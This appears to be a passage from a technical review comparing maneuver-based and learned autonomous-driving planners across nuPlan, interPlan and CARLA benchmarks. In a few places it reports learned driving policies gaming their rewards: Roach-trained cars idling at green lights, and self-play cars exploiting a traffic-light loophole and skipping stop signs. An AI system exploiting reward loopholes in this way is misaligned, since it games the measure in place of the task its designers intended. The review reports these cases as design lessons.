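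The first of EUDM's four stages always continues the ego vehicle's current action, and the plan may change action only once after that. A plan can keep the current action throughout or switch at one of three points to one of the eight other actions, which gives 3 × 8 + 1 = 25 plans. Without the limit of one change, there would be 9³ = 729. Each additional stage adds eight plans, whereas without the limit it would multiply the total by nine.

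Under this rule, EUDM, like multipolicy decision-making, cannot plan to pull out, overtake and pull back in. It has to choose the first lane change without simulating the second, then find the second when it replans, 20 times a second.

Other drivers can keep their lane, change left or change right, so eight of them have 6,561 combinations of intentions. EUDM reduces this number separately for each of its own plans:

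1. It selects the cars close enough to matter.
2. Among these, it looks for cars whose three intentions have similar probabilities.
3. It simulates what these cars might do if nobody reacted to anyone else, and checks whether the result would be dangerous.
4. It combines the possible intentions of the dangerous cars only, and keeps a limited number of combinations.

If two of the eight cars are dangerous, there are 3² = 9 combinations. With 25 plans for the ego vehicle, that makes 225 simulations instead of 729 × 6,561, or about 4.8 million.

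In a simulated test on a ring road, EUDM was too close to another vehicle in 0.3% of frames, compared with 3.0% for a version without the search for risky intentions and 4.2% for multipolicy decision-making. On a second track with dense merging traffic, the figures were 2.5%, 4.3% and 4.8%. But EUDM drove about 8–11% more slowly than the version without the search.

When EUDM assigns a high probability to one of a driver's possible intentions, it simulates only that one, however dangerous the others would be. IGP2's collision tests showed the risk of this kind of simplification.

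### EPSILON on the road

EPSILON, from the same research group as EUDM, uses the same approach, with five stages of 1 second each. It has 33 plans when all nine actions are available. To limit computation, it also assumes that other drivers' intentions stay the same throughout each simulation. According to Ding and colleagues, updating them at every step would make the number of possibilities grow exponentially again.

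This assumption makes a backup plan important in case another driver doesn't yield as expected. EPSILON therefore starts a lane change only if it also has a safe alternative, such as canceling the lane change. It also corrects simulated actions that violate Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances and for how to respond when a car is too close. In the hardest merging test, removing these protections hardly changed the average speed but raised the safety cost from 16.8 to 147.2. The safety cost is itself based on RSS, which somewhat favors the version with the protections, but the version without them also came close to a collision.

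Ding and colleagues tested EPSILON on a busy urban expressway in four drives of about 12.5 kilometers each. The car used cameras and radar but no detailed map. It completed 40 of 49 lane changes, and the human driver took over seven times, or about once every 7 kilometers. The backup plan worked only four of the ten times the car needed it, which is less reliable than one would expect from the design. In the third drive, which included traffic jams, the car completed five of eight lane changes and the driver took over three times.

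The researchers had tuned the car to drive assertively, which probably led to more takeovers. They attribute three of the seven takeovers to badly timed lane changes caused by noisy sensor data, two to aggressive drivers who blocked the car, one to sudden braking ahead and one to a wrong estimate of another driver's intention. Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that better sensing would have helped more than simulating more combinations of intentions.

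### Mobileye's argument for semantic actions

Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has also argued that high-level actions keep planning manageable. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) applies this idea to learning. A learned policy chooses "Desires", which aim for comfortable driving, and a trajectory planner that isn't learned enforces hard safety constraints. An "Option Graph" organizes the decisions into a hierarchy, which effectively reduces the number of decisions between an action and its outcome. This makes it easier to tell which decision led to a good or bad result, so training depends less on chance.

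*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the Mobileye paper that introduced RSS, argues more broadly that a "semantic" language for driving, which includes high-level actions, keeps the computation needed for planning from growing exponentially with either time or the number of road users.

The claim about time is convincing, since most of the saving from maneuvers comes from making fewer decisions. High-level actions alone don't support the claim about road users, since EUDM uses them and still needs a separate method to limit the combinations of other drivers' intentions. RSS can help because it lets a planner check a safe distance for one car at a time, so eight cars require eight checks rather than thousands of combinations. But a distance rule can't predict whether the driver behind will make room, which determined whether the car got past the obstacle in EPSILON's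 merging test.

### Measured planning times

The table includes figures from systems described in earlier sections. They come from different computers and cover different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. TreeIRL, for example, is fast partly because it doesn't consider lane changes.

| System | What the figure covers | Time or rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT (2021) | Goal recognition only | 4.9 ms |
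| OGRIT (2022) | Goal recognition with hidden areas | 26 ms |
| EUDM (2020) | Choosing maneuvers for the next 8 s | 20 decisions per second |
| EPSILON (2021) | Choosing maneuvers, then computing a trajectory | Under 50 ms for each step |
| COR-MCTS (2025) | Tree search over six maneuvers | 114 ms (median) |
| TreeIRL (2025) | Tree search over speed within one lane | About 10 ms |

In EPSILON's measurements, the time to choose a maneuver rises with the number of vehicles, while the time to compute the trajectory stays almost constant. EPSILON produces 20 plans a second by overlapping the two steps, choosing a maneuver from new data while it finishes computing the previous trajectory. But a new observation still has to pass through both steps, which can take up to about 100 milliseconds. At 80 km/h, the car travels 2.2 meters in that time.

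None of the planners in the table plans for possible hidden road users as GOFI does, and Hanna and colleagues do not report how long GOFI takes. With eight observed cars, three goals each and five hiding places, GOFI would need to compute 1,536 plans. It makes a decision every second, so a single processor would have about 0.65 milliseconds per plan, and sixteen processors working in parallel would have about 10.

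## How maneuver-based planners drive compared with learned ones

To find out whether maneuvers make a car drive better or worse, researchers would have to run a maneuver planner and a learned planner on the same scenes, with the same information about the traffic, in a closed-loop test where the other cars react to the ego vehicle. IGP2 does not appear to have been tested this way. Albrecht and colleagues compared it only with other hand-written planners, mostly variants of IGP2 itself, in their own scenarios and towns.

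Other researchers could run the comparison, because IGP2's code is public, as its developers mention in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022). But later studies have used IGP2 for other purposes. The GRIT study tested only its goal recognition on recorded traffic, and Gyevnar and colleagues used its decisions to generate explanations. The full planner does not seem to have a published score on nuPlan or CARLA, the two most widely used driving simulators. Some later tree-search planners also lack such scores. Niu and colleagues, for example, compared theirs with versions of the same planner on four scenes they had selected from a public dataset.

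Closed-loop testing matters because good predictions don't guarantee good driving. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) built a small network called PDM-Open that receives the route and the car's recent motion, but no information about other cars. It scored 86 out of 100 for predicting what a human driver did next, the highest of any planner they tested. When it drove the car, it scored 50 to 54, because its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. A simple rule for following the car in front scored 38 for prediction and 76 to 77 for driving.

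The closest available evidence compares hand-written planners with learned ones, and most of those hand-written planners don't use maneuvers.

### PDM-Closed on nuPlan

nuPlan contains 1,300 hours of recorded driving and a simulator that starts from moments in the recordings. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the ego vehicle for 15 seconds. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does (non-reactive traffic) or brake for vehicles in front of them (reactive traffic). The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, time to collision, speed and comfort. A planner that causes a collision usually gets zero for the scene.

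The car-following rule that scored 76 to 77 is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is over twenty years old. It keeps the car in its lane and computes only an acceleration:

acceleration = *a* (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)ᵟ − (*s*\*/*s*)²)

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the car in front and *s*\* the gap the driver wants to keep. The exponent δ determines how early the car eases off as it approaches its target speed. Suppose *a* is 1 m/s², δ is 4, the car is at half its target speed, and the gap is twice *s*\*. The acceleration is then 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 m/s². If the gap shrinks to *s*\*, the acceleration falls to about zero.

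Dauner and colleagues found that any single target speed made the car too aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others. Their planner PDM-Closed therefore tries several:

1. It finds the lanes along the route and uses their center line as its path.
2. It predicts that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction for 8 seconds.
3. It creates 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit) and three positions (on the center line or 1 meter to either side).
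4. It simulates 4 seconds of each candidate, including the errors the car's controller will make in following it.
5. It scores the results for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best would cause a collision within 2 seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

The researchers tested it on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes of 14 types.

| Planner | Type | Reactive traffic | Non-reactive traffic |
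|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 |
| Replay of the human drive | – | 80 | 94 |

PDM-Closed beat the best learned planner by 20 points. It also beat the replayed human drive in reactive traffic, but this doesn't mean that it drives better than a person, because a replay can't respond when other cars behave differently than they did in the original drive.

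PDM-Closed also had an advantage, because its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own.

An engineer can read PDM-Closed's 15 scores much like the values in IGP2's search tree. But its candidates are speeds and offsets, such as "60% of the speed limit, 1 meter left of center", not named maneuvers, and it cannot change lanes. Its score of 92 therefore shows that most scenes in Val14 don't require a choice between maneuvers. They also seem to require little insight into other drivers, since PDM-Closed assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, the same assumption that slowed down IGP2's variants. Some prediction is still necessary, because the reactive score fell to 86 without any forecast.

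### Rare situations

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder test, interPlan, which adds obstacles, pedestrians, traffic or a new destination to nuPlan scenes. It has eight types of scene, with ten scenes of each, and the planners were not trained on any of them. The table shows the best learned planner, DTPP, and three rule-based ones. MOBIL is a rule for when a lane change is safe.

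| Scenes | DTPP | IDM | IDM with MOBIL | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18 | 0 | 21 | 18 |
| Accident site | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 44 | 66 | 66 | 48 |
| Nudging around a parked vehicle | 10 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Lane changes, light traffic | 40 | 61 | 71 | 62 |
| Lane changes, medium traffic | 36 | 61 | 21 | 62 |
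| Lane changes, heavy traffic | 34 | 61 | 70 | 62 |
| All of interPlan | 25 | 31 | 31 | 42 |
| Val14, for reference | 73 | 77 | 75 | 92 |

PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, but it still came first. The five learned planners scored between 4 and 25, which contradicts the common expectation that learned planners handle unfamiliar situations better than rule-based ones.

Even a score of 42 overstates how well PDM-Closed drove. It did not reach the goal lane in any lane-change scene, but it earned partial credit for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. The lane-change scenes supplied more than half of its points, and it averaged about 30 in the other 50 scenes.

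IDM with MOBIL is the closest to a maneuver planner in this comparison, since its lane change has a start condition. It reached the goal lane 52% of the time, more often than any other planner, but it avoided collisions in only 80% of the lane-change scenes. Its average score in those scenes was 54, lower than the 62 of PDM-Closed, which never changed lanes. Some collisions happened because the controller swung from side to side while merging, and others because the planner wrongly predicted that cars behind would brake. Hallgarten and colleagues conclude that most planners can't prepare for a gap, influence other drivers or abandon a lane change. A tree search like IGP2's might help planners prepare for a gap, but nobody seems to have tried it on interPlan.

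IGP2 gets stuck behind a double-parked van. It would probably get stuck in interPlan's overtaking scenes too and score zero, because interPlan gives no points for getting stuck. PDM-Closed managed only the easiest of the ten scenes, which had no oncoming traffic.

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses interPlan's tools to build another set, InterPlan-LongTail, which also has 80 scenes in eight groups. Scores on the two sets are not comparable.

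### Adding rules to a learned planner

Another way to use rules is to have hand-written code correct the trajectories a network proposes. In *Int2Planner*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a network with and without this step. Their network places 64 points along the possible routes, generates a trajectory toward each, and estimates which trajectory is best. The points serve as short-term destinations, somewhat like IGP2's goals, but unnamed. The table also includes Test14-hard, a set of more difficult nuPlan scenes.

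| Planner | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Hard set, non-reactive | Hard set, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 76 | 77 | 56 | 62 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 85 | 77 | 73 | 62 |
| Int2Planner (learned) | 79 | 77 | 70 | 68 |
| Int2Planner with rules | 84 | 83 | 75 | 75 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 93 | 92 | 66 | 76 |

PDM-Hybrid adds a network to PDM-Closed, and the network changes only the part of the trajectory more than 2 seconds ahead. The simulator's controller doesn't use that part, so the car drives as it would with PDM-Closed.

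Adding rules to Int2Planner raised its score by about 5 to 7 points in all four tests. Since the network stayed the same, this is good evidence that rules can still improve a learned planner.

On the hard set, PDM-Hybrid lost 27 points in non-reactive traffic and fell behind both learned planners, but it kept a narrow lead in reactive traffic. Neither kind of traffic is realistic. Dauner and colleagues describe nuPlan's non-reactive cars as too aggressive, because they ignore the ego vehicle, and its reactive cars as too passive. The size of the drop may also depend on how researchers select hard scenes. If they look for scenes where PDM-Closed does badly, as Hallgarten and colleagues did in a similar search, its low score is partly a result of that selection.

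### Reinforcement learning narrows the gap

Most of the learned planners above imitate recordings of human drivers. A planner trained by reinforcement learning instead drives in simulation and learns from the consequences of its own mistakes. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 2 million parameters this way. It receives an overhead picture of the scene and outputs the car's action without choosing a maneuver first.

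The reward at each step is

*r* = *RC* × (product of the *p* factors) − *T*

*RC* is the percentage of the route the car covers in that step. Each *p* is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it doesn't. With invented numbers, a car that covers 0.5% of the route while breaking a rule with a factor of 0.8 gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A major infraction such as a collision ends the drive, so the car gets no further reward. *T* is an additional penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights.

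Jaeger and colleagues chose this simple reward because complicated ones have loopholes. The reward function for Roach, the reinforcement-learning driver that TCP imitates, rewards the car at every moment for having the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars learned to keep waiting when the light turned green, because another red light would soon bring more reward. With CaRL's reward function, a car gets no reward for waiting.

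On Val14, the learned planner came within 1.5 points of PDM-Closed:

| Planner | Type | Non-reactive | Reactive | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 104 ms |
| PLUTO | Imitation with rules | 92.6 | 89.7 | 237 ms |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | 14 ms |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 | 138 ms |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 | 107 ms |

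In 2023, the best purely learned planner was 20 points behind. CaRL also lost less than a point when the traffic reacted, while the two imitation planners lost about 7 and 8.5 points. This supports the explanation that imitation planners do badly when traffic behaves differently from the recordings they were trained on.

The rule-based planner led by a wider margin in CARLA. On the longest6 v2 benchmark, which has 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometers with several staged dangers on each, the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73, CaRL 64 and the imitation planner PlanT 62. But PDM-Lite receives from the simulator the type of each upcoming danger, which no real car would have, and it has special rules for some types. CaRL drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite on average but completed only 82% of the route distance, while PDM-Lite completed 100%.

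One of CaRL's two main failures was missing highway exits. A maneuver planner with an "exit right" action would at least evaluate the exit explicitly, but COR-MCTS's predecessor showed that such a planner can also miss exits if it doesn't plan far enough ahead.

### Self-play

In self-play, a network learns by driving among copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used this method in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), with a simulator called Gigaflow. One network with 6 million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 per simulated world. Random settings make some drivers cautious and others likely to run red lights, and no driver can see another's settings. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

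The network has no maneuver library and no search. During training, it learned to merge alternately with other cars and to turn around in several moves when an accident blocked the road. In IGP2, an engineer would have to write such behaviors first. People still chose the network's reward terms, which include reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, and obeying lights and stop signs.

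Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the Gigaflow network beat the previous best planners, including hand-designed ones, on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator based on Waymo's recordings) without training on any of the three. If this result holds up, rule-based planners no longer lead on nuPlan. However, Jaeger and colleagues left Gigaflow out of their main comparison, so we can't tell from it whether Gigaflow drives better than CaRL.

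Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) later used the same approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* to train a larger type of network on the map of a real city. It fell short of Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, partly because the cars exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. This shows how much self-play depends on the reward, but the study changed both the network and the map, so it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. An engineer could add a missing stop-sign rule directly to a hand-written planner, but with self-play someone has to change the reward and train the network again.

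Self-play drivers may also develop habits that work only with each other. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that they may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers, so its method adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would.

### Changing only what the planner chooses

The comparisons so far change many things at once, including the training method, the network and the rules. To isolate the effect of maneuvers, researchers would have to compare the same learner with maneuvers and with low-level controls, keeping everything else the same.

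Hallgarten and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, using the same language models in two versions of a planner. In one version, the model chooses among five named behaviors once a second: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake an obstacle, or stop and wait. A filter first removes behaviors that are impossible in the scene, much as IGP2's start conditions do. Each behavior specifies a center line and an offset, and the PDM-Closed planner then searches for a trajectory around them. In the other version, the model outputs the car's future positions directly.

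| interPlan score | Llama-7B | Llama-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses a named behavior | 53 | 48 | 40 |
| Model outputs positions | 16 | 17 | 22 |

The difference is large, but it doesn't measure the value of maneuvers alone, because only the first version used PDM-Closed to find a good trajectory. The researchers also fine-tuned the second version, but not the first, on 600 ordinary scenes.

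A more informative comparison is between the first row and PDM-Closed alone, which uses the same trajectory search and scored 42. Adding named behaviors changed that score by +11, +6 and −2 points. With Llama-7B, the score rose from 9 to 28 in the overtaking scenes and from 0 to 20 at accident sites. The car reached the goal lane in 43% of the lane-change scenes, up from none, but the share without a collision fell from 100% to 87%.

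The behaviors helped at least partly because they let PDM-Closed search in places it couldn't otherwise reach, such as the next lane. A program that chose among the same center lines and offsets without naming them might do just as well. The language models often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until the car got stuck, and their decisions often contradicted their own analysis of the scene. These models are old, and a current one would probably choose better.

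Studies of reinforcement learning offer less than one might expect:

- *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers seven CARLA studies in which one level chooses maneuvers and another carries them out. It credits this design with faster learning and better interpretability. But the studies use different maneuvers and different low-level controllers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect.
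- *Developing Driving Strategies Efficiently* (2023) has a more suitable design, in which the same learning method receives either low-level actions or longer "skills". However, the skills come from training and have numbers instead of names, so the experiment is about longer actions rather than readable ones.
- *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares sets of steering and throttle settings that range from 42 combinations down to 6. All of them are low-level actions, so the study can't show what maneuvers would add.

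Tests of DriveMA and Counterfactual VLA also compared versions with and without meta-actions while keeping the network the same, and meta-actions gave some benefit in both. But the network still had to generate a path to go with the label, and neither test was closed-loop. The readable decision trees that Paleja and colleagues trained also drove well, but they output low-level controls rather than maneuvers, so those results don't show how well maneuver-based planners drive.

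Planning with maneuvers could make a car drive better or worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* points out that continuous controls are harder to learn, but that sudden switches between discrete actions can make the car jerk.

A cleaner experiment would train CaRL twice, with the same reward and the same amount of simulated driving. One version would control the car directly, as it does now, and the other would choose among IGP2's macro actions. The test should include highway exits, where macro actions ought to help, and parked vans, where being limited to a short list of them ought to make the driving worse.

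### What simulators cannot show about road safety

Even a perfect simulator score would be weak evidence of how often a car crashes. Val14 has 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each, or about 4.7 hours of driving. A planner that completed all of them without a collision could still have a true rate of up to about one collision every 373 scenes, or one every hour and a half. The scenes are also too short to test whether a car can navigate a series of junctions.

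The best planners' remaining failures often come from the simulator. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20, the car started in an impossible position or an object suddenly appeared in front of it, and in 8, a simulated driver did something unrealistic, such as running a red light. Gigaflow's network had 15 collisions in a set of scenes the same size as Val14. By its developers' own analysis, nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, and in four, a simulated pedestrian walked into the car. A difference of one or two points at the top of the table may therefore have little to do with how well the planners drive.

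A planner can also score well on nuPlan by driving illegally. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, nuPlan ignores red-light violations, rewards progress and penalizes hard braking, so running a red light can raise the score.

Longer simulations can provide enough driving to measure rare events. Gigaflow's network drove an average of 3 million kilometers between incidents in simulation, but this figure applies to real streets only to the extent that simulated road users behave like real ones.

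nuPlan also gives planners a detailed map and the correct position of every object, so its scores leave out perception errors, such as those behind some of the takeovers in EPSILON's road test. Jaeger and colleagues leave the transfer from simulation to real cars to future work. Chen and colleagues have driven Int2Planner for hundreds of kilometers in cities, which shows that it can run in a real car but is far too little to measure a crash rate. Waymo's comparison with human drivers used more than 100 million miles.
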